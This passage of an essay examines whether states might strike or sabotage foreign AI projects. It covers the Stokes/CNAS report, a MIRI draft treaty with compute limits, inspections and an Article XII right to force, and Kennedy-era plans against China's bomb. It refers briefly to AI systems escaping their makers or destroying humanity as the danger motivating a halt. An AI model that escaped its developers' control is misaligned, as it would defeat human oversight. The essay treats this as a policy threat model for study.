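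Many countries, including the target, could share a fear of losing control of AI, which makes a coalition at least conceivable. Few would join a war just to preserve American superiority over China. A state moved mainly by rivalry therefore has more reason to act alone, but a weaker claim to be acting for everyone.

### The Stokes report

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, is the most prominent recent discussion of American action against a Chinese AI project, and it is mostly about rivalry. It was written by Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS. Stokes served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president, according to USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024).

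Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers the choices of both governments as first one and then the other gets it. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

One of Stokes's nine recommendations to American policymakers is a tabletop exercise in which officials would decide whether to intervene in a hypothetical crisis over a Chinese AGI project. They could well decide against intervening. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Those preparations fit the rivalry motive much better than the safety one. None of the nine recommendations concerns stopping an American project.

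Elsewhere in the report, Stokes discusses the means of intervention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes one passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and another in which Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins also attributes to the report the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," which describes what is feasible but does not advise doing it.

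Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, a week after publication. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on South China Morning Post reporting. He compared this to the way earlier policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked out its consequences for policy. The article does not report him calling for an attack now.

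Much of the coverage left out that difference. The German technology site WinFuture ran its story under the headline *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "crazy proposal", and described the proposal as the United States bombing China's AGI data centers. Wilkins mocked the idea as a plan to flatten the competition. *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a Chinese video report by 看看新闻全球眼, presented the talk of strikes in its headline as a sign of American anxiety and featured Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, as its expert.

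华侨网 acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but argued that merely discussing strikes so openly damages relations. In the same article, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, made a more substantial criticism, warning of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack data centers because of how China might or might not use them in the future.

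Hartung objects to the strikes, and Stokes could accept much of his objection while still wanting the exercise. Governments plan for many things they hope never to do, and officials who have thought about a strike beforehand may be less likely to order one in a panic. But public planning has drawbacks. The report came out shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, and Chinese officials who read about it had a new reason to disperse or hide their computers.

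### Would an attack be worth it?

Preventive war makes sense only if the rival's advantage would be large and lasting. If China reached AGI first, its lead might be short. The United States has several times as much computing power, so it could probably catch up much faster than a country with few chips. An American government would then be risking a war to avoid being behind for some months. Supporters of a strike could answer that a few months would be enough to give China a lasting advantage if AI were improving itself very quickly. That is possible, but the United States would also have the least time to find and destroy the project in that case.

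Attacking one building may not stop the technology from spreading. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that China could very likely steal current American models if it wanted to, and so might stay competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes how Chinese companies also release increasingly capable models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. An attack in China would not remove copies in other countries. It could still destroy the chips a developer needed to train its next model, so this objection to an attack is strongest once training has finished.

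In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would bring dominance, because he thinks it is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. Building a perfect missile shield would pose similar problems, and an enemy could still smuggle bombs in.

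Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country with a vastly larger economy than its opponent could usually raise enough soldiers and tanks to conquer it. Fearon thinks that even enormous growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. If he is right, the shift in power that is supposed to justify a preventive war with China would be much smaller than the war's advocates fear, while the war would do far more harm than most past wars.

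Fearon concedes that the argument fails if an AI could have practically unlimited powers, such as controlling the minds of enemy leaders. But he adds that racing to get such an AI first would then make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The only rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Fearon offers this to show where unlimited speculation leads, but Yudkowsky would accept much of it as policy.

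Fearon argues against the rivalry motive but says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems acting on their own. Nuclear deterrence offers no obvious protection against a system that has escaped its makers, so someone who fears loss of control can accept his argument about deterrence and still want to stop the project. Mueller cautions that even a mistaken belief in a coming breakthrough could lead a government to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would prefer that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive coming second without attacking.

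A strike would also give other countries a justification they could use themselves. Data centers have already been attacked in war. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, as Brookings recounts in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was responding to an American military operation, so its attack did not set a precedent for preventive force. The United States would set one if it bombed a Chinese data center in peacetime because China was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. China could then use the same argument to justify striking Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and it would have better evidence for that argument as long as American companies are ahead.

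## How would a coalition enforce a halt?

A rule that covered Colossus 2 as well as data centers in China would remove that objection if the United States and China had both agreed to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team drafted such a rule in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary. They offer it as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

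Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from building it. They would also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop it in non-member countries. They could still run existing AI models and train small new ones.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips and propose changes to the limits. Article III requires consensus for every proactive council decision and gives each council member a veto over the Technical Body. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them as members. The council could amend the agreement without their consent.

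### What members could not do

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The upper limit on computing power for training is low. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited computing power instead and left a margin for error.

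Within 120 days, members would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters based the 16-chip threshold on how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two training limits. The table shows those times beside the drafters' judgments of how easily others could find each cluster.

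| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably within reach of intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Low |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Low |

The ban is weakest against clusters in the middle of the table. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks, and foreign governments might never notice. The chips for such a cluster may already be outside official records, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

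The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because better algorithms would let a small cluster do the work of a large one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) counted small data centers and the research ban among the hardest parts to verify. He worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside before the inspectors arrived, then assign top scientists to a secret project.

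### From a suspicion to a sanction

Suppose a member with no seat on the council has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents in a converted aluminum smelter, where heavy power use would look normal, and has started a large training run. An engineer at the site reports it to an American diplomat. Under Article X, members would have to offer the engineer and the engineer's family asylum or similar protection. The employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement, and any retaliation would violate the treaty. American intelligence could then check the report by satellite and other means, which members promise not to obstruct.

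Washington would notify the suspected state, the council and the Director-General. Article XI gives the suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation.

If the explanation did not satisfy Washington, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The suspect would have to open the smelter within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the suspect and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

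Although these deadlines are short for diplomacy, the cluster in the smelter would break the ban after 28 hours, before the acknowledgment was due. By the end of the fifth day it would have performed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The council would then need time to decide, and the draft sets no deadline for its decision. Washington could save several days by requesting an inspection immediately, because Article X does not require it to wait for the explanation.

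Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, so crossing it would not in itself be a disaster. But they estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken nine times as much computing power. The five-day wait would become riskier every year unless the research ban worked or the Technical Body kept lowering the limits.

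If the inspectors found the cluster, the council could order closer monitoring or make the state give up its chips. It could also call for sanctions or recommend force, but each member would decide for itself whether to take part. In his talk, Scher suggested treating a persistent violator much as the UN treats North Korea, with economic sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets, and destroying its AI infrastructure only if those failed.

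### When the suspect has a veto

If the hidden cluster were in Texas or Inner Mongolia, the United States or China could block the inspection. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, and no rule makes a council member stand aside when it is the suspect. Either country could also prevent the council from finding it in violation or calling for sanctions against it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Scher and colleagues borrowed the challenge inspection from that treaty but not its voting rule. In their commentary, they say that no agreement can succeed without both powers and that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests, so a veto may be needed to get them to sign.

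The veto matters less at declared data centers, because inspectors and monitoring equipment would be there continuously, and an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve each medium-sized training run. Each power would also run its own verification effort and receive everything the Technical Body learned. But challenge inspections are most useful at undeclared sites. If the suspect blocked an inspection there, the accuser would have to rely on satellite images, intercepted messages and informants. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, since the government might be protecting an unrelated military secret.

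Barring a suspect from voting would let the accuser decide alone on a council of two, although the cap of 20 inspections a year would limit harassment. Adding members would help only if the council also stopped requiring consensus, because otherwise each new member would have a veto too.

### Force without a vote

The last step is a Protective Action (sabotage, seizure or attack) under Article XII. Under the draft, "a State Party may undertake" such an action if there is credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. The council may recommend force beforehand, but a member can act without its recommendation, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

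Article XII therefore authorizes some unilateral action in advance. The members would have agreed on the rules together, but one government could judge the evidence and order the attack by itself. Every member would have this right, not only the two on the council. If India and Pakistan both joined, each could attack the other's data centers based on its own reading of the intelligence.

The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, so a state that could stop a project by disabling its power supply should not destroy the campus. Force must also be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But members may skip those measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that can break the ban in 28 hours is plainly time-sensitive, and the exception could cover most cases in which a government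 would seriously consider an attack.

Attackers would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. At the start, or as soon as security allowed, they would have to publish the purpose of the action, its targets and the conditions for ending it, so that those under attack would know how to make it stop. They would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips.

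The draft does not define "credible evidence", but under Article II, members are to assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore need evidence only of the unauthorized training, which is easier to check than motive. But the same assumption would apply to a group of hospitals that trained a very large medical model without permission.

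Members would also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that met these conditions. If the United States bombed a secret Chinese data center, China would already have agreed not to treat the attack as aggression. But China would surely argue that the attack had not met the conditions, so the promise did not apply. Countries outside the agreement would not have made this promise.

Scher and colleagues considered leaving all this unwritten, as similar agreements often do, but decided that an explicit threat would deter cheating better and that written conditions might reduce abuse. They add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it believes its security requires. The United States could indeed bomb a data center without Article XII. The text presents such attacks as pre-emptive self-defense under the UN Charter, although most would be preventive and many lawyers would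 dispute the claim.

The larger problem is that a government could claim a treaty right under Article XII to attack a rival's suspected site, even though the rival could veto an inspection of it. If the rival blocked an inspection, the accuser could live with the doubt, impose its own sanctions, or use force on evidence that nobody had checked on the ground. The right to attack would be much less dangerous if the treaty included a stronger right to inspect.

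### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw under Article XV if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving if credible evidence showed that it was working on superintelligence.

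The drafters were thinking of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They want to make withdrawal useless to a state that wants to race ahead on AI. A small country could hardly avoid these terms by staying out, because Article XII also applies to non-members and members would refuse to sell it AI chips. But nobody could force the United States or China to surrender its chips without risking a major war, so if either withdrew, the clause would depend on its government giving them up voluntarily.

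Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards. Each power could install switches to permanently disable the other's clusters, or both could keep important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it if either power withdrew. They left these out of the draft to keep such measures to a minimum.

### An alliance of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that Washington and Beijing would put their rivalry aside and accept large costs if their leaders came to see superintelligence as at least as dangerous as the Nazis. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Wartime costs have also been large: at the peak of the Second World War, the United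 States spent more than 40 percent of its annual output on the war.

The comparison also explains why MIRI doesn't want to rely on ordinary nonproliferation, which lets a few countries keep a dangerous technology while denying it to most others. In this coalition, the leading powers would give it up too. The comparison suggests that the halt could be temporary as well. The Allies planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting, and MIRI similarly wants governments to use the halt to work on the problems that must be solved before anyone can build superintelligence safely.

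The analogy with the Allies is weakest on enforcement. The Allies faced an enemy outside their alliance and did not have to search one another's factories. In an AI coalition, the two leading members would also be the states most able to break the agreement, so each would have to treat the other as the chief suspect. MIRI concedes that critics could say the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat. Wartime coalitions also tend to end when the danger does, but this one might have to last for decades without a visible attack to hold it together.

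MIRI also writes that some powerful actors will find superintelligence so tempting that nobody can deter them, and that a coalition must prevent them from being able to build it. Yet the commentary on Article XII calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two views are compatible if most governments would respond to threats and the coalition kept chips away from the rest. But if a government already had the chips and couldn't be deterred, the coalition could stop it only by sabotage or attack.

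### Pooling the chips instead

Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep their chips and run them under supervision. A rival design would go further and concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites under an international organization, which would develop advanced AI there and share it with member states. This design is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four neighbors placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority after the Second World War.

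Such an organization could often enforce its rules without damaging anything. It could deny a violator its newest models, then all its advanced models, and finally most computing power. Each harsher penalty would require a larger majority of votes. Members would also hold remote off-switches for the hardware, which perhaps 30 percent of them could activate together. Unlike on MIRI's council, no single great power could veto action against a dangerous project.

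A low threshold could let a hostile bloc with 30 percent of the votes shut down computers on which other members' economies depended. Pooling would also require much more trust at the start, because the United States would have to place several times as much computing power as China under common control, and every member would have to believe that nobody could capture the organization. Even with most of the chips under the organization's control, this design, too, keeps single-state attacks in reserve for extreme cases, partly as a defense against the organization itself. It would put the sites far from cities to limit the harm from such attacks.

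### How far governments have gone

Governments have not begun to negotiate anything like either plan. Since the Beijing meeting of May 2026, American and Chinese officials have mostly worked on ways to talk. In September their teams discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, but their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

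The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which makes it sound closer to the MIRI plan than it is. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government called the forum simply an AI dialogue. The two governments said they would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its launch in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

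Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026), and the new American limits on Chinese companies' overseas computing took effect the same day. They agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how it would ensure this (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

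Scher and colleagues sketched a six-stage path to their agreement. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders ruling out certain uses of AI, and the second includes secure communication channels between senior officials. The two governments have done parts of both, but they would still have to negotiate limits on training in the third stage and put the agreement into force in the fourth.

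The main obstacle is what the leaders believe. MIRI imagines one of the two powers being fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other having enough doubt to pause. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi insists on human control of AI, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to stop developing it.

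If American intelligence noticed an alarming training run in China, Washington could still use the incident channel to ask about it, much as it could under Article XI. But Beijing would have no deadline for answering and no duty to admit inspectors, and the training run would not violate any agreement because the two governments have not agreed on any limits.

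## What happened when Washington sought Moscow's help against China's bomb?

By the summer of 1963, Washington and Moscow had reached about the same stage with nuclear weapons. They had just agreed to set up an emergency hotline, but they had no agreed limits on their own weapons or anyone else's. President John F. Kennedy still hoped the Soviet Union would help him stop China from building an atomic bomb, by force if necessary.

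Much of the story stayed secret for decades. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed it from declassified American documents. Mao Zedong started the Chinese program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, then withdrew its support in 1959 and 1960 without delivering the sample bomb it had promised. By 1963 the two communist powers were quarreling openly, so Kennedy thought Moscow might cooperate.

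### A bargain over Germany and China

On January 10, 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless Beijing gave up its program. Twelve days later, Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's chief opponent from the late 1960s on.

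The veteran diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to him the next day to suggest a bargain. Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China, so the two governments could agree to ban tests and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and then jointly compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary."

On April 29, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, reported on ways to make China accept a test ban. They considered diplomacy, propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks on nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought it "unrealistic" to use open force to make China sign, because it might then break its word. He warned that if the United States acted alone, China might well retaliate, the fighting could spread, and Washington would have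 trouble justifying its actions to the world. Soviet cooperation in the airstrikes could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence."

The likely reason is that China had only one powerful ally, and without it Beijing would have had little to gain by fighting back. But the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would agree. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), the Chiefs also overestimated Moscow's influence in Beijing because they had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was.

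Bundy was perhaps the first senior American official to ask the Soviets directly. At lunch on May 17, he proposed a private exchange of views on the Chinese bomb to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin refused and complained about the multilateral force, an American plan for nuclear missiles at sea that NATO allies, including West Germany, would help control. Bundy argued that the plan would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and discourage it from taking risky action on its own, but he did not persuade Dobrynin.

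In June a Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, outlined how joint action might proceed in a paper titled "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). Moscow would first try to persuade Beijing. If milder measures failed, the two powers would jointly bomb a small set of Chinese installations from the air. Barber believed Moscow would never agree to this unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the multilateral force.

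Kennedy raised the idea of giving up the force at a cabinet meeting a few weeks before Harriman left for Moscow. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy dropped the idea. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, spoke of an "accidental" bombing that Washington would arrange with Moscow, as described in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

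### Khrushchev changes the subject

Harriman arrived in Moscow on July 14 to negotiate the test ban. In a message dated July 15, Kennedy told him to stress that even a small Chinese nuclear force would be very dangerous to everyone. Kennedy also asked him to find out whether the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action." Accepting American action would have required much less of Khrushchev, since he would only have had to stand aside.

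Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, met with Khrushchev for more than three hours that afternoon. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* is the American record of the meeting. When Harriman asked about the People's Republic of China, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where it was. He suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa.

Harriman tried again later in the meeting, saying he wanted to discuss what would happen when China exploded a bomb. Khrushchev replied that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, which took enormous investment, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate a stockpile. A Chinese test, he argued, would therefore not change the balance of forces. When his visitors sided with him against Beijing's views on nuclear war, he joked that Harriman wanted to get him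 expelled from the party, because people could say that a capitalist supported him.

Three days later, in a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that he had raised China whenever he could with both Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without success. He planned to say less about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because the Soviets would probably bring up the multilateral force and he would have to back down. He was asking for a very large favor and had nothing to offer on the issue Dobrynin had raised in May.

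Before the mission ended, Khrushchev gave two more reasons for refusing. He said China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, because countries without them shouted the loudest. He also would not agree to isolate China while France, an American ally with its own bomb, refused to join the test ban.

Khrushchev's unspoken reasons may have mattered more. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow over communist doctrine. The Soviet and Chinese parties were competing for the loyalty of communists everywhere, and a leak that Khrushchev was discussing an attack on a fellow socialist country with the Americans would have badly damaged his standing. On July 22, while Washington and Moscow were still talking, China's official news agency was already accusing Washington of courting Moscow to keep China from getting the bomb, according to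 a report carried by the N.Z. Press Association.

Moscow opposed the Chinese bomb. In the State Department intelligence memorandum *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) judged that Moscow had already done nearly everything short of drastic measures to slow the program. The withdrawal of Soviet specialists in the summer of 1960 probably set the program back most. Moscow also wanted to use the test ban to make China look like the only holdout. In a second *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported that the Soviets wanted the pressure on Beijing to appear to come from other countries, especially poorer ones.

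Hughes thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to use force unless China became so aggressive and so well armed that it threatened Soviet security. The two superpowers wanted the same outcome but disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Khrushchev thought a serious Chinese arsenal was years away, and an attack would have hurt him politically much more than it would have hurt Kennedy.

### Plans without Moscow

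American planning continued after Khrushchev's refusal. On July 31 William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a conventional attack plan that would delay the Chinese program as much as possible. The plan they finished in mid-December required many bombing sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

Washington also turned to Taiwan, where the Nationalist government that had lost the Chinese civil war still hoped to retake the mainland. Its security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, visited Washington in September and proposed commando raids on China's nuclear plants, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether planes could really carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible.

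Kennedy had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He told Chiang he did not want another operation based on hope and asked for better intelligence first. The CIA's director and Chiang then agreed to set up a joint planning group, which could not launch a raid without approval from the top of both governments. Any such raid would have been unilateral American action with Taiwan's help, since no other country would have agreed to it or known of it.

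The plans were not very secret. In September and October the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power by whatever means. Alsop thought a "few rather small bangs" would be enough.

### Robert Johnson's two questions

According to Burr and Richelson, no civilian official had yet examined the idea of an attack in detail. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, set out to do so. He had already been studying what China would do with a bomb if the United States left it alone.

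In a paper of October 1963, Robert Johnson argued that a nuclear-armed China would probably do little. American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States for a long time. Beijing would therefore be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack. Johnson worried more that frightened neighbors would move closer to China, but he thought Washington could counter this by reassuring them. His analysis removed much of the case for preventive force, which depends on expecting a large shift in power. Robert Komer, on the White House staff, wrote that there would therefore be less incentive to attack.

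The second study, Johnson (1964), *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, considers open American air attack, bombing by Taiwan, agents on the ground and sabotage teams dropped from the air. Robert Johnson ruled out the agents because the United States had none in place, and the Taiwanese bombers because nobody would believe that Washington was uninvolved. A sabotage team of about a hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and damage key equipment before Chinese forces destroyed the team. But China would then strengthen security at its other plants, so several teams would have to strike at once.

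He estimated that an attack would, at best, put the known facilities out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. China would rebuild, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A longer delay would require destroying laboratories and probably killing scientists, but the laboratories might look like any other building in aerial photographs. China might also retaliate against Taiwan, and Washington would then have to choose between accepting the damage and widening the war.

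Robert Johnson also asked what could justify an attack. From the start he ruled out a bare "power play", by the United States alone or with the Soviet Union, because it would do too much political damage. Soviet participation might have made an attack much less dangerous, as the Joint Chiefs thought, but Johnson believed that agreement between two powerful governments could not by itself make it legitimate.

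He considered whether treaties could provide the missing justification. If enough countries agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, people might begin to assume that no new country had a right to the bomb. An attack on a country that openly broke the rules could then look like enforcement. In a summary written that June, he conceded that world opinion might accept such an attack.

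The April study is much more doubtful. The draft treaties of the time contained no sanctions, and according to the study, agreement on military ones seemed impossible. Even if countries agreed on economic sanctions, the study found "a very wide logical, legal and political gap" between that agreement and an American attack on a China that had never signed. Agreeing to economic penalties would also create a presumption against military ones. The study predicted that France would stay out and that the Soviet Union probably would not join without France.

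Fairness was another obstacle. Robert Johnson warned that if the nuclear powers kept making weapons, critics could describe an attack as an effort by a white nation to keep nonwhite countries permanently inferior in military power. The negotiations would also probably take longer than China needed to test a bomb. Once it had tested, most governments would treat China as an established nuclear power, like France.

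Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty would address the lack of sanctions by including a right to use force. The gap Robert Johnson identified would remain for any country that refused to sign.

He concluded that a Chinese bomb was not dangerous enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. Covert action seemed the most politically feasible option, and he thought it would be easier to defend as part of a response to Chinese aggression. It is unknown whether Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, saw the full study. But Rusk sent him a short summary of the planners' views at the end of April, including the advice against a preventive attack.

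### The decision and the test

On September 15, 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test seemed close, the president's top advisers decided it would be better to let the test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." They would consider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning to China or even joint preventive action. The president approved all this the same day.

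McGeorge Bundy met Dobrynin on September 25. Dobrynin now spoke frankly about the split with China and blamed Mao for it, but he took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said it would have a psychological effect in Asia that did not matter to his government. China exploded its first bomb on October 16.

The American election was less than three weeks away, and President Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. That gave him a strong reason to avoid a crisis, whatever his advisers thought of the military arguments. But he had let them approach Dobrynin during the campaign, so the election can't be the whole explanation.

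The test also showed that American analysts had badly misread the program. They had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had. They believed Baotou housed a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. They knew of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but thought it too small to produce weapons-grade uranium, because it seemed to have room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages required. In fact, Baotou had no plutonium reactor, and Lanzhou was producing satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964.

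The error also affected the predicted date. In August 1964 the CIA recognized from satellite photographs that the test site at Lop Nur could be ready within two months. But its analysts thought China lacked the plutonium for a bomb and would not test until after the end of the year. On October 15 CIA scientists dropped that argument and said a test could come at any time, most likely within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. Scientists who examined the radioactive debris soon found that the bomb had used uranium.

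A commando raid on Baotou alone, the target Kennedy had asked about, would have missed both the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and the complex at Jiuquan where China built the bomb. In April 1964, Robert Johnson named only Baotou and Lanzhou as known production sites, though he suspected there were others. Workers at Jiuquan made the first nuclear components for the device that same month. An air attack on both known sites could still have set China back by damaging Lanzhou, which American analysts believed was unfinished.

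Taiwan's intelligence service had reported that Lanzhou was active in 1963. On this point the United States knew less than its partner, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously, perhaps because Taiwan, which wanted an attack more than any other government did, had the strongest reason to exaggerate.

### Was Kennedy serious?

In 1988, the historian Gordon Chang first documented that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force. That same year, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent." Burr and Richelson mostly side with Chang. They cite the attack plans, the talks with Taiwan and a large intelligence effort. They also show that Bundy himself had passed Kennedy's instructions to the CIA and twice sounded out Dobrynin. Foster recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to think aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane"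 to destroy the Chinese plants.

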